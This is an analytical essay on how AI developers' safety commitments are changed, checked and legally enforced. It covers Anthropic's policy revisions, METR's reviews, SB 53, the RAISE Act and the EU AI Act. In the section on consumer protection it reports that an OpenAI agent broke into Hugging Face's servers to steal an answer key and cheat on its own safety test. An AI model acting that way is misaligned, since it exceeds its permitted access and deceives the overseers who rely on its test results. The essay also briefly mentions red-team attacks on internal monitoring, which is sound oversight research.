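With three months' notice, the smaller company would accept a pause of up to seven months instead of four, and the larger one up to three and a half months instead of half a month. The three-month gain does not shrink as the company grows, so notice is most useful when the stakes are highest.

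A 90-day notice period would have made a difference in May 2025. The change to the insider rule would not have taken effect until 12 August, so Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the broader security standard or wait. The notice period would not have mattered for the tougher research threshold of July 2026, which would still have taken effect on 6 October, about five weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold reached. A company that foresees a problem can also give notice early, so that the change takes effect by the time it is needed.

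Requiring notice for every change need not delay improvements, because a company can voluntarily follow a stricter rule before it takes effect. It also avoids arguments over which changes loosen a commitment. If only those changes required notice, the company would have a reason to describe them as clarifications.

An outside veto could block a bad change rather than just postpone it. Anthropic could give the Trust a veto by changing only a few words, so that amendments require the Trust's approval instead of consultation. The Trust must already approve reviewers and Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk.

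A veto's value depends on who holds it. The holders would need enough technical knowledge to tell a revision that fixes a mistake from one that lets the company avoid a commitment, and enough independence to refuse when refusal would cost the company billions of dollars. They might also block a needed correction, or be persuaded by the same arguments as the board. The Trust is separate from the board but still part of Anthropic's own structure, so a body with no ties to the company would offer stronger protection.

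Another option is to apply looser rules only to models whose training starts after the change. Claude Opus 4 would then have stayed under the broader security standard however early Anthropic had published the new one. The company could still learn from experience, but it couldn't loosen a rule to release the model that had prompted the change. It would have to set its rules before knowing exactly which ones would obstruct a release.

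This works better for some commitments than for others. A company can fairly easily keep the old release conditions for one model. Separate security standards are harder to maintain because the same staff, networks and data centres handle several models, so the company might have to protect everything to the older standard. Developers also build new models out of old ones, so they would have to define when training starts. Otherwise a company could rename a half-finished model and claim the looser rule.

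For Anthropic, the most practical option seems to be requiring advance notice of changes and applying them only to later models. Anthropic could still have corrected its testing schedule or moved a badly placed threshold, though it might have had to keep the mistake for one more model. But these rules would not have preserved the pause pledge for long. Anthropic could have announced in February 2026 that the pledge would end in May but still cover any model already in training, and every later model would have been exempt. Only someone with the power to block the change could have kept the pledge in force.

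## Verification: who can check whether a commitment was kept

Even a commitment that a company cannot easily change is worth little if nobody can tell whether the company kept it. Suppose a developer promises to assess each new model and to stop training if the risk is too high. A reviewer with access to its files can confirm that staff wrote the assessment on time and that the right people signed it. Judging whether the assessment was correct takes expertise and access to the evidence behind it. Confirming that training has stopped requires checking what the developer's computers are doing.

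Outside review of companies' risk judgements has grown quickly since late 2025, but the public still mostly has to take a company's word on whether it has kept a pledge to pause.

### What Anthropic must report

Anthropic's policy requires it to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must describe the dangers it considered, its test results and its safeguards, and judge how much risk remains. It must also discuss noteworthy cases where its safeguards changed or departed from their description in the previous report.

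The reports cover every publicly available model. They cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly more risk, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines after one report and before the next that an internal model is significantly riskier than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish a separate analysis.

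Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, among others. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the February report presumably overstated the company's protection, and its readers could not have known.

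### When an outsider must review the report

Anthropic says it is working towards full outside review of its Risk Reports. For now, it must obtain a review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model (one past the automated research threshold) and is significantly redacted in its public version. A report counts as significantly redacted if its readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each make that finding.

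Both conditions must hold, so Anthropic could publish a complete report on a model that automates all its research without having anyone review the report, though any outside expert could criticise it. A heavily redacted report on a model just short of the threshold is more worrying, because outsiders could not see all the evidence and no reviewer would have seen it either.

The threshold condition depends on Anthropic's own finding. Zinner reports that Anthropic based its November declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. Read literally,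 the policy allows Anthropic to have reached the threshold without having a highly capable model, in which case the declaration did not make any outside review compulsory.

| Arrangement | What it can check | When it applies | Does it depend on Anthropic finding the research threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | Anthropic's own account of its risks | Every three to six months | No, but Anthropic decides which internal models are risky enough to include |
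| Compulsory outside review | Risk judgement and redactions | The report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted | Yes |
| Outside review requested by the Trust | Risk judgement and redactions | Whenever the Trust asks | No |
| Procedural review by a third party | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | About once a year | No |
| Unredacted report for at least 200 employees | Risk judgement and redactions | Every report | No |
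| Staff reports of suspected breaches | Any part of the policy | At any time | No |

The Trust could fill the gap by requesting reviews itself. It had not requested any for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the threshold, so the reviews of that report appear to have been voluntary.

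### Who reviews, and when

The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic is supposed to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them.

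METR has written most of the published reviews. It relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. But it depends on companies for access. Its *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among those that have provided access and tokens for its evaluations and research. A harsh review might make a company less willing to give it access again.

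When a review is compulsory, Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report and decided on any development or release plans that depend on it. A critical review could still lead them to reconsider. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report.

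METR took much longer than 30 days to review the August report. It published its review of the chapter on misalignment on 20 October, 67 days after the report came out, and its review of the chapter on automated research on 5 November, 83 days after. A review that uses interviews and internal data can hardly be finished in a month, but models change quickly while it is under way. METR's November conclusion that risk was low applied to Anthropic's models as of mid-July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training two more models, Model 3 and Model 4, by the time that conclusion was published.

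### Employees as checkers

Employees work at the company all year and may notice things a visiting reviewer would miss. The 200 or more who receive a complete Risk Report can object if the public version omits something important, although the policy does not specify how Anthropic picks them.

Under Version 2.2, staff reported suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who might have been involved. Anthropic must now offer other recipients, including an executive who does not report to that officer. If a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect people who report suspected breaches from retaliation. It gives the board quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" also tell the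 public.

In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is useful because the policy involves so many judgement calls, and few people want to accuse a colleague of breaking a rule they aren't sure they understand.

Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. The promise does not mention confidentiality. A former researcher could presumably say that she thought a risk estimate was wrong, but might not be free to publish the data that convinced her.

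The yearly procedural review still does not cover whether a risk judgement was right, and the policy does not require the company to publish the result.

### What the reviews have concluded

METR has tended to agree with Anthropic about how much risk there is while doubting parts of the argument.

The series began in October 2025, when METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR asked for more non-public evidence, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version.

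METR (2026) reviewed the later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 using its own measurements of the model as well as Anthropic's evidence. It also saw five passages that the company had removed from the public text, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR judged the February Risk Report less favorably, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review alongside the original and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. Because METR published both reviews, readers can see what the report originally lacked. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold from the public the evidence it shared for this review.

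Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that in October 2026 METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's chapter on misalignment but affirmed that the risk was low. The November review was similar, but METR also thought the models might already have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' separate study of Anthropic's pace that this threshold seemed to have been crossed already, in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

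Anthropic declared the threshold reached five days after METR published, but it had already warned investors, in an earlier version of its prospectus, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The sequence therefore doesn't show that outside scrutiny forced the declaration. METR's work may have influenced the timing, or Anthropic and METR may have been relying on the same data.

A reviewer's agreement that the risk is low is reassuring, particularly if the reviewer is willing to criticise the company's reasoning. But if that reasoning is weak, the conclusion rests on whatever else convinced the reviewer, which the public may not be able to see either. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, in METR's study of Anthropic's pace, the company redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate of how much AI had contributed, including the majority of the evidence METR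 found most convincing. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. The concern about helping others speed up is a reasonable safety argument, but both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much weight each had.

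### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under its framework, OpenAI relies mostly on people within its own structure to check its commitments: the Safety Advisory Group, the leaders it advises and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In 2025, the company also promised to publish its findings with each frontier release. That promise does not cover models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released.

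The safety cases that OpenAI has proposed for its training runs could help, because a structured argument gives a reviewer specific claims to test. If the company argued that a run was safe because its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, an outsider could try to get something past the monitoring. METR reported a similar test in October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March, also found several. These tests produced evidence that did not depend on either company's description of its own safeguards. It is unclear whether OpenAI would let outsiders read its safety cases.

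It is also unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has ever committed to outside review under set conditions, as Anthropic has. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger of AI agents operating inside these companies without authorisation. METR stated that, beyond what the report noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. This serves readers better than the heavily redacted study of Anthropic's pace, although the assessment covered only one month.

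xAI was not among the participants in the pilot, though it has given METR some access for other work. Since then, it has signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, as have Google and Meta.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work alongside their staff. OpenAI promised to introduce a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the idea to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks.

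Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or some details of model architecture. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

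The terms of publication matter at least as much as the laptops. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what they cover. The redactions in METR's November study were made under a separate arrangement that began before the embedded scheme. If press reports list every category, commercial sensitivity alone would not justify a redaction under the new terms, and Anthropic would have found it harder to withhold so much of that study.

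These terms followed difficult negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose the limits on access.

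Only METR has terms this generous. Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

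Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. The METR team would have to read a huge number of internal documents while designing its own tests, so it would inevitably miss some things. He is probably right that six people can't review everything, but they can follow up whatever looks most suspicious, and staff can't be sure in advance what that will be.

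A bigger difference from bank supervision is that Anthropic chose its examiners and agreed the terms with them. METR can publish what it finds, but nothing Anthropic announced lets METR stop a training run.

OpenAI has demonstrated less so far. The three-week test of its monitoring gave outsiders a close look at one system, but it is unclear whether the company has since given any evaluator the continuing access it promised in September.

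### Could an outsider see a training pause?

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy can require the company to delay development, but it does not assign anyone outside the company to confirm that the delay is happening. If a developer announced that it had stopped training its most capable model for three months, outsiders could look at its releases, its use of computing power and what its staff say.

Release dates are the easiest evidence to follow and probably the least informative. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October 2026 and had released none of them when METR published its study in November, though it kept launching other models. If it had stopped all training in October, it could have kept releasing finished models for some time, and the public might not have noticed. A company can also release nothing for months while it trains at full speed. Mowshowitz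 notes that people who look only at Anthropic's public models can argue that its progress has been fairly steady apart from one jump, whereas the internal models clearly show acceleration.

Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can estimate how much power they use. But power use does not show whether the chips are training a new model, running small experiments or answering customers' questions. If a company pauses a main training run that uses 15% of its computing power and uses those chips to serve customers, its total power consumption stays the same. If it leaves them idle, consumption falls by 15%, which an outsider could mistake for maintenance or low demand. Training compute is also an unreliable guide to progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, so someone tracking only training compute would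 have missed it.

Staff accounts are the most promising source of evidence. Many engineers would know if a big training run had stopped, and a company would struggle to keep all of them quiet about a fake pause. But an employee may see only one project, and companies restrict sensitive information more tightly as they grow. Those who do know may be bound by confidentiality or own shares whose value depends on whether the pause was real. Anonymous claims are also hard for the public to check.

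A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little such evidence adds. Say an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the pause is real. Three months without a release would be 90% likely during a real pause and 70% likely otherwise, since long gaps are common. Seeing such a gap should raise the outsider's confidence to:

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.35) ≈ 56%

Two more independent signs of the same strength would raise the outsider's confidence that the pause is real only to about 68%. The signs would not be fully independent, because a shortage of chips, for example, could both delay a release and reduce power use. Suppose instead that an evaluator who can read the company's records of training jobs would confirm a real pause 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. A single confirmation would raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to 95%.

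The METR team at Anthropic might be able to do this if its access covers those records. The central log of AI development that Anthropic plans to build would make this easier, but the company would also have to state exactly which work it had stopped. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and let other runs continue. An evaluator who found machines running would have needed a list of the paused jobs to know whether any of those machines should have been idle.

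## Legal enforcement: which promises an outsider can enforce

A company that breaks its own safety policy does not necessarily break the law. Governments can change that by requiring developers to follow whatever they publish, by punishing false claims about safety, or by setting a limit on risk that applies regardless of what the company wrote. California and New York rely mostly on what the company has published. The European Union also limits risk, though developers have considerable influence over the limit.

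### California's SB 53, step by step

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

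A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of internal use. The duty to comply makes the company's own text legally binding.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

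- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The developer can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This is much weaker than a notice period because the developer can publish both after the change. On a literal reading, a company could loosen a rule on Monday, release a model under it on Tuesday and publish the new text and justification four weeks later. It would still have to publish a report on the model by the day of release, summarizing its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

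The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The public cannot request these summaries because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. The ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

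The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. The law does not specify whether a missing safeguard is one violation or a new one for each day or each model. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, so anyone injured by a model would have to rely on other laws.

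Employees who work on severe safety risks have stronger rights. If their company punishes them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, they can sue it, recover their legal fees and ask for a court order. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

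### Whether SB 53 can force a pause

SB 53 does not require anyone to pause. A framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, but the law sets no level of risk at which the company must not proceed. A company can comply without a pause clause, but if its framework includes one, the company must follow it until it changes the text.

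The act also gives the attorney general no power to order a company to stop. California's general law on unfair competition lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. The attorney general might therefore combine the two laws to seek a court order, though nobody appears to have tried this.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, told Mission Local that the bill could also have led to mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent loss of control.

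### Ambiguity as a defence

Suppose two developers keep training a model after finding that it has a dangerous ability. The first had written that it would stop within a day of such a finding, and the second that it would "consider appropriate measures". Although both did the same thing, only the first has clearly broken SB 53, because its promise was precise.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how this can work. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the release as the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but activated the associated safeguards.

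The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra protections at this level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that a model needed these protections only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but noted that it had explained its reading in the system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

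The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked this ability. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Calvin did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI could have violated SB 53 even if it acted in good faith, because the law's good-faith exception covers statements, such as a claim to have complied, but not the duty to follow the framework. If the system card changed the framework's meaning instead of just clarifying it, OpenAI may also have had to publish a modified framework and justify the change.

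The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said companies could "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, as long as they followed it and were honest about it.

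Vague wording was common before the law took effect. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, criticised Anthropic's ASL-3 rules on releasing models for describing high-level outcomes without measurable protocols. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against a set of criteria. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, but a company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

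It is too early to tell whether SB 53 has made this better or worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. A law that requires frameworks to cover ten topics tends to produce longer documents, but it gives companies little reason to make their promises precise.

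### Which document is legally binding

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and other laws, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The table compares the policy with Anthropic's description of the compliance framework.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
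|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Written to satisfy SB 53 and other laws |
| Scale of harm | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems | Legal definitions, such as SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control |
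| Duty to delay | In some competitive situations | Anthropic's description mentions none |
| Consequence of a breach | Corrective action by Anthropic | Up to $1 million per violation in California |

The legal document therefore covers more kinds of danger, and much smaller disasters, than the voluntary one, which contains many of the promises that interest critics. This separation has a reasonable purpose, since Anthropic would probably set easier Roadmap goals, or none, if it could be fined for missing them. But it also means Anthropic could ignore a duty to delay under Appendix A without obviously breaking SB 53.

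The attorney general would still have two possible arguments. The first is that the Responsible Scaling Policy is a framework under SB 53, whatever Anthropic calls it, because it fits the law's definition quite well: "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk. Anthropic could respond that the law binds it only to the framework it published to comply. The second argument, which is safer, relies on the ban on false statements, because that ban covers any claim about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Breaking a voluntary promise would not itself violate the ban, but falsely telling the public that the promise had been kept would.

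Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition intensified. About two months later, it removed the pause pledge from its voluntary policy. The law would have allowed this even if that policy had been the framework SB 53 requires, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the day of the change.

OpenAI made a similar separation in May 2026, three months after the Midas complaint, when it designated its new Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) as its framework under SB 53. The instruction to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework.

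In the legal framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model within acceptable levels "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which implies that one above them may not be, but OpenAI does not state this. The framework requires only "appropriate" safeguards, so a complaint like the Midas Project's would now have less specific wording to rely on. OpenAI may not have intended this, since it also wrote the document to meet European rules.

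### New York, Illinois and a possible federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final version dropped the ban and followed California's approach. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

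Illinois has a related measure, SB 315. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would codify SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, but by August it was arguing that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

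SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A federal version of the California and New York laws would require developers nationwide to follow their own frameworks, but it would not require a pause unless Congress added that separately.

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. These developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

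The Code has the closest thing in current law to a general pause clause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must reduce them before it proceeds, which may mean holding back, restricting or recalling the model.

Each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them. The main difference from a voluntary framework is that the company must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Office can ask for more information, test the model itself and disagree with the company's assessment.

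The Code is voluntary, so the Commission would have to base a penalty on the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. These powers began only on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how the Commission uses them. They cover models on the European market and may be much less effective against a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California.

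### Consumer protection and charity law

OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow SB 53's incident reporting rules are. Most of the events a developer must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent could break into another company's servers without meeting any of these conditions.

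State attorneys general therefore also turned to other laws. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI that its agent had attacked Hugging Face to steal an answer key and cheat on its own safety test. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that the coalition believes OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation, according to Mission Local.

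Consumer protection law mostly punishes deception. If a company advertises a safeguard it does not have, a state can sue without proving that a catastrophe occurred. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can take the number of people misled into account, so the total could exceed SB 53's $1 million penalty. A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because the state would generally have to show that the company did not intend to keep the promise when it made it, or kept repeating it after abandoning it.

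OpenAI has a further legal obligation because it began as a charity. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing its plan to become a more conventional company. They told its board that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this (MLex, 2025). In the agreements that allowed the restructuring that October, OpenAI accepted that its Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permitted it. The committee does not have to use this power, but OpenAI cannot remove it as easily as it could remove a sentence from its Preparedness Framework.

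### Anthropic's prospectus and securities law

When a company first sells shares to the American public, buyers can sue it over a material falsehood or omission in its prospectus without having to prove that it intended to deceive them. The usual legal protection for companies' forecasts does not apply to these offerings. A careless statement about safety could therefore cost a company far more in a prospectus than in a blog post.

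Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another warning that Anthropic might discover a model's abilities only after release and have to withdraw, retrain or modify it "at significant expense".

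These warnings, which do not promise safety, mainly protect Anthropic, because investors who read them would struggle to argue later that the company had hidden the danger.

The filing promised little that Anthropic would do alone to slow AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted it to mean that the company would host outside evaluators regardless of what others did, but that any wider slowdown had to include the whole industry. He also thought Anthropic was understating its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, its legal risk could instead come from pausing, because shareholders might complain about an expense that the prospectus had not led them to expect.

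Securities law has probably helped with disclosure. A company has to correct important information before it sells shares, and Anthropic used an amended prospectus to announce that it had reached its automated research threshold. But securities law protects investors, not the public. If Anthropic ignored a promise to pause and its share price rose, shareholders would have no loss to claim.

Anthropic's shareholders have one more option because the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if they think the directors have failed to do this. However, courts give directors a lot of discretion, and the shareholders most able to sue may have the least interest in a pause.

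### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor could still face a lawsuit for deception, based on that claim rather than on the accord.

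### What a violation would cost

The table compares who can enforce each law or agreement and what they can demand.

| Law or agreement | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general; employees in retaliation cases | $1 million per violation | None in the act itself |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No general ban on dangerous releases |
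| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU |
| Consumer protection law | State attorneys general and, in some cases, customers | Varies by state | Courts can ban a deceptive practice |
| Securities law | Federal regulators and investors | Fines and investors' losses | None |
| White House accord | Nobody | None | None |

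A company with revenue of $47 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes.

The European maximum is far higher. For the company with $47 billion in annual revenue, it is 3% of turnover, or $1.41 billion, which is about 11 days of revenue. California would have to prove 1,410 violations and win the maximum penalty for each to reach the same sum.

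However, the EU bases its limit on fines on the previous financial year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. According to The New Republic, Anthropic reported that its revenue had risen by 1,300% in a year, or fourteenfold. For a company growing that fast, 3% of the previous year's turnover would equal about 19 hours of current revenue.

A fine deters a company from breaking a pause clause only if it costs more than the pause. Suppose delaying a model would cost the company just 1% of its $47 billion annual revenue, or about $39 million a month. Avoiding even one day of delay would save it more than $1 million. If the company were sure to be fined $1.41 billion, the fine would outweigh a delay of up to three years. But if it thought it had only a 5% chance of having to pay, the expected fine would be about $70 million, less than the cost of a two-month delay.

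## The compliance record: have companies done what they wrote?

With penalties this small, companies largely decide for themselves whether to keep their commitments. Researchers have scored the companies several times, but mostly on what they have written or disclosed, because outsiders rarely see what a company does.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

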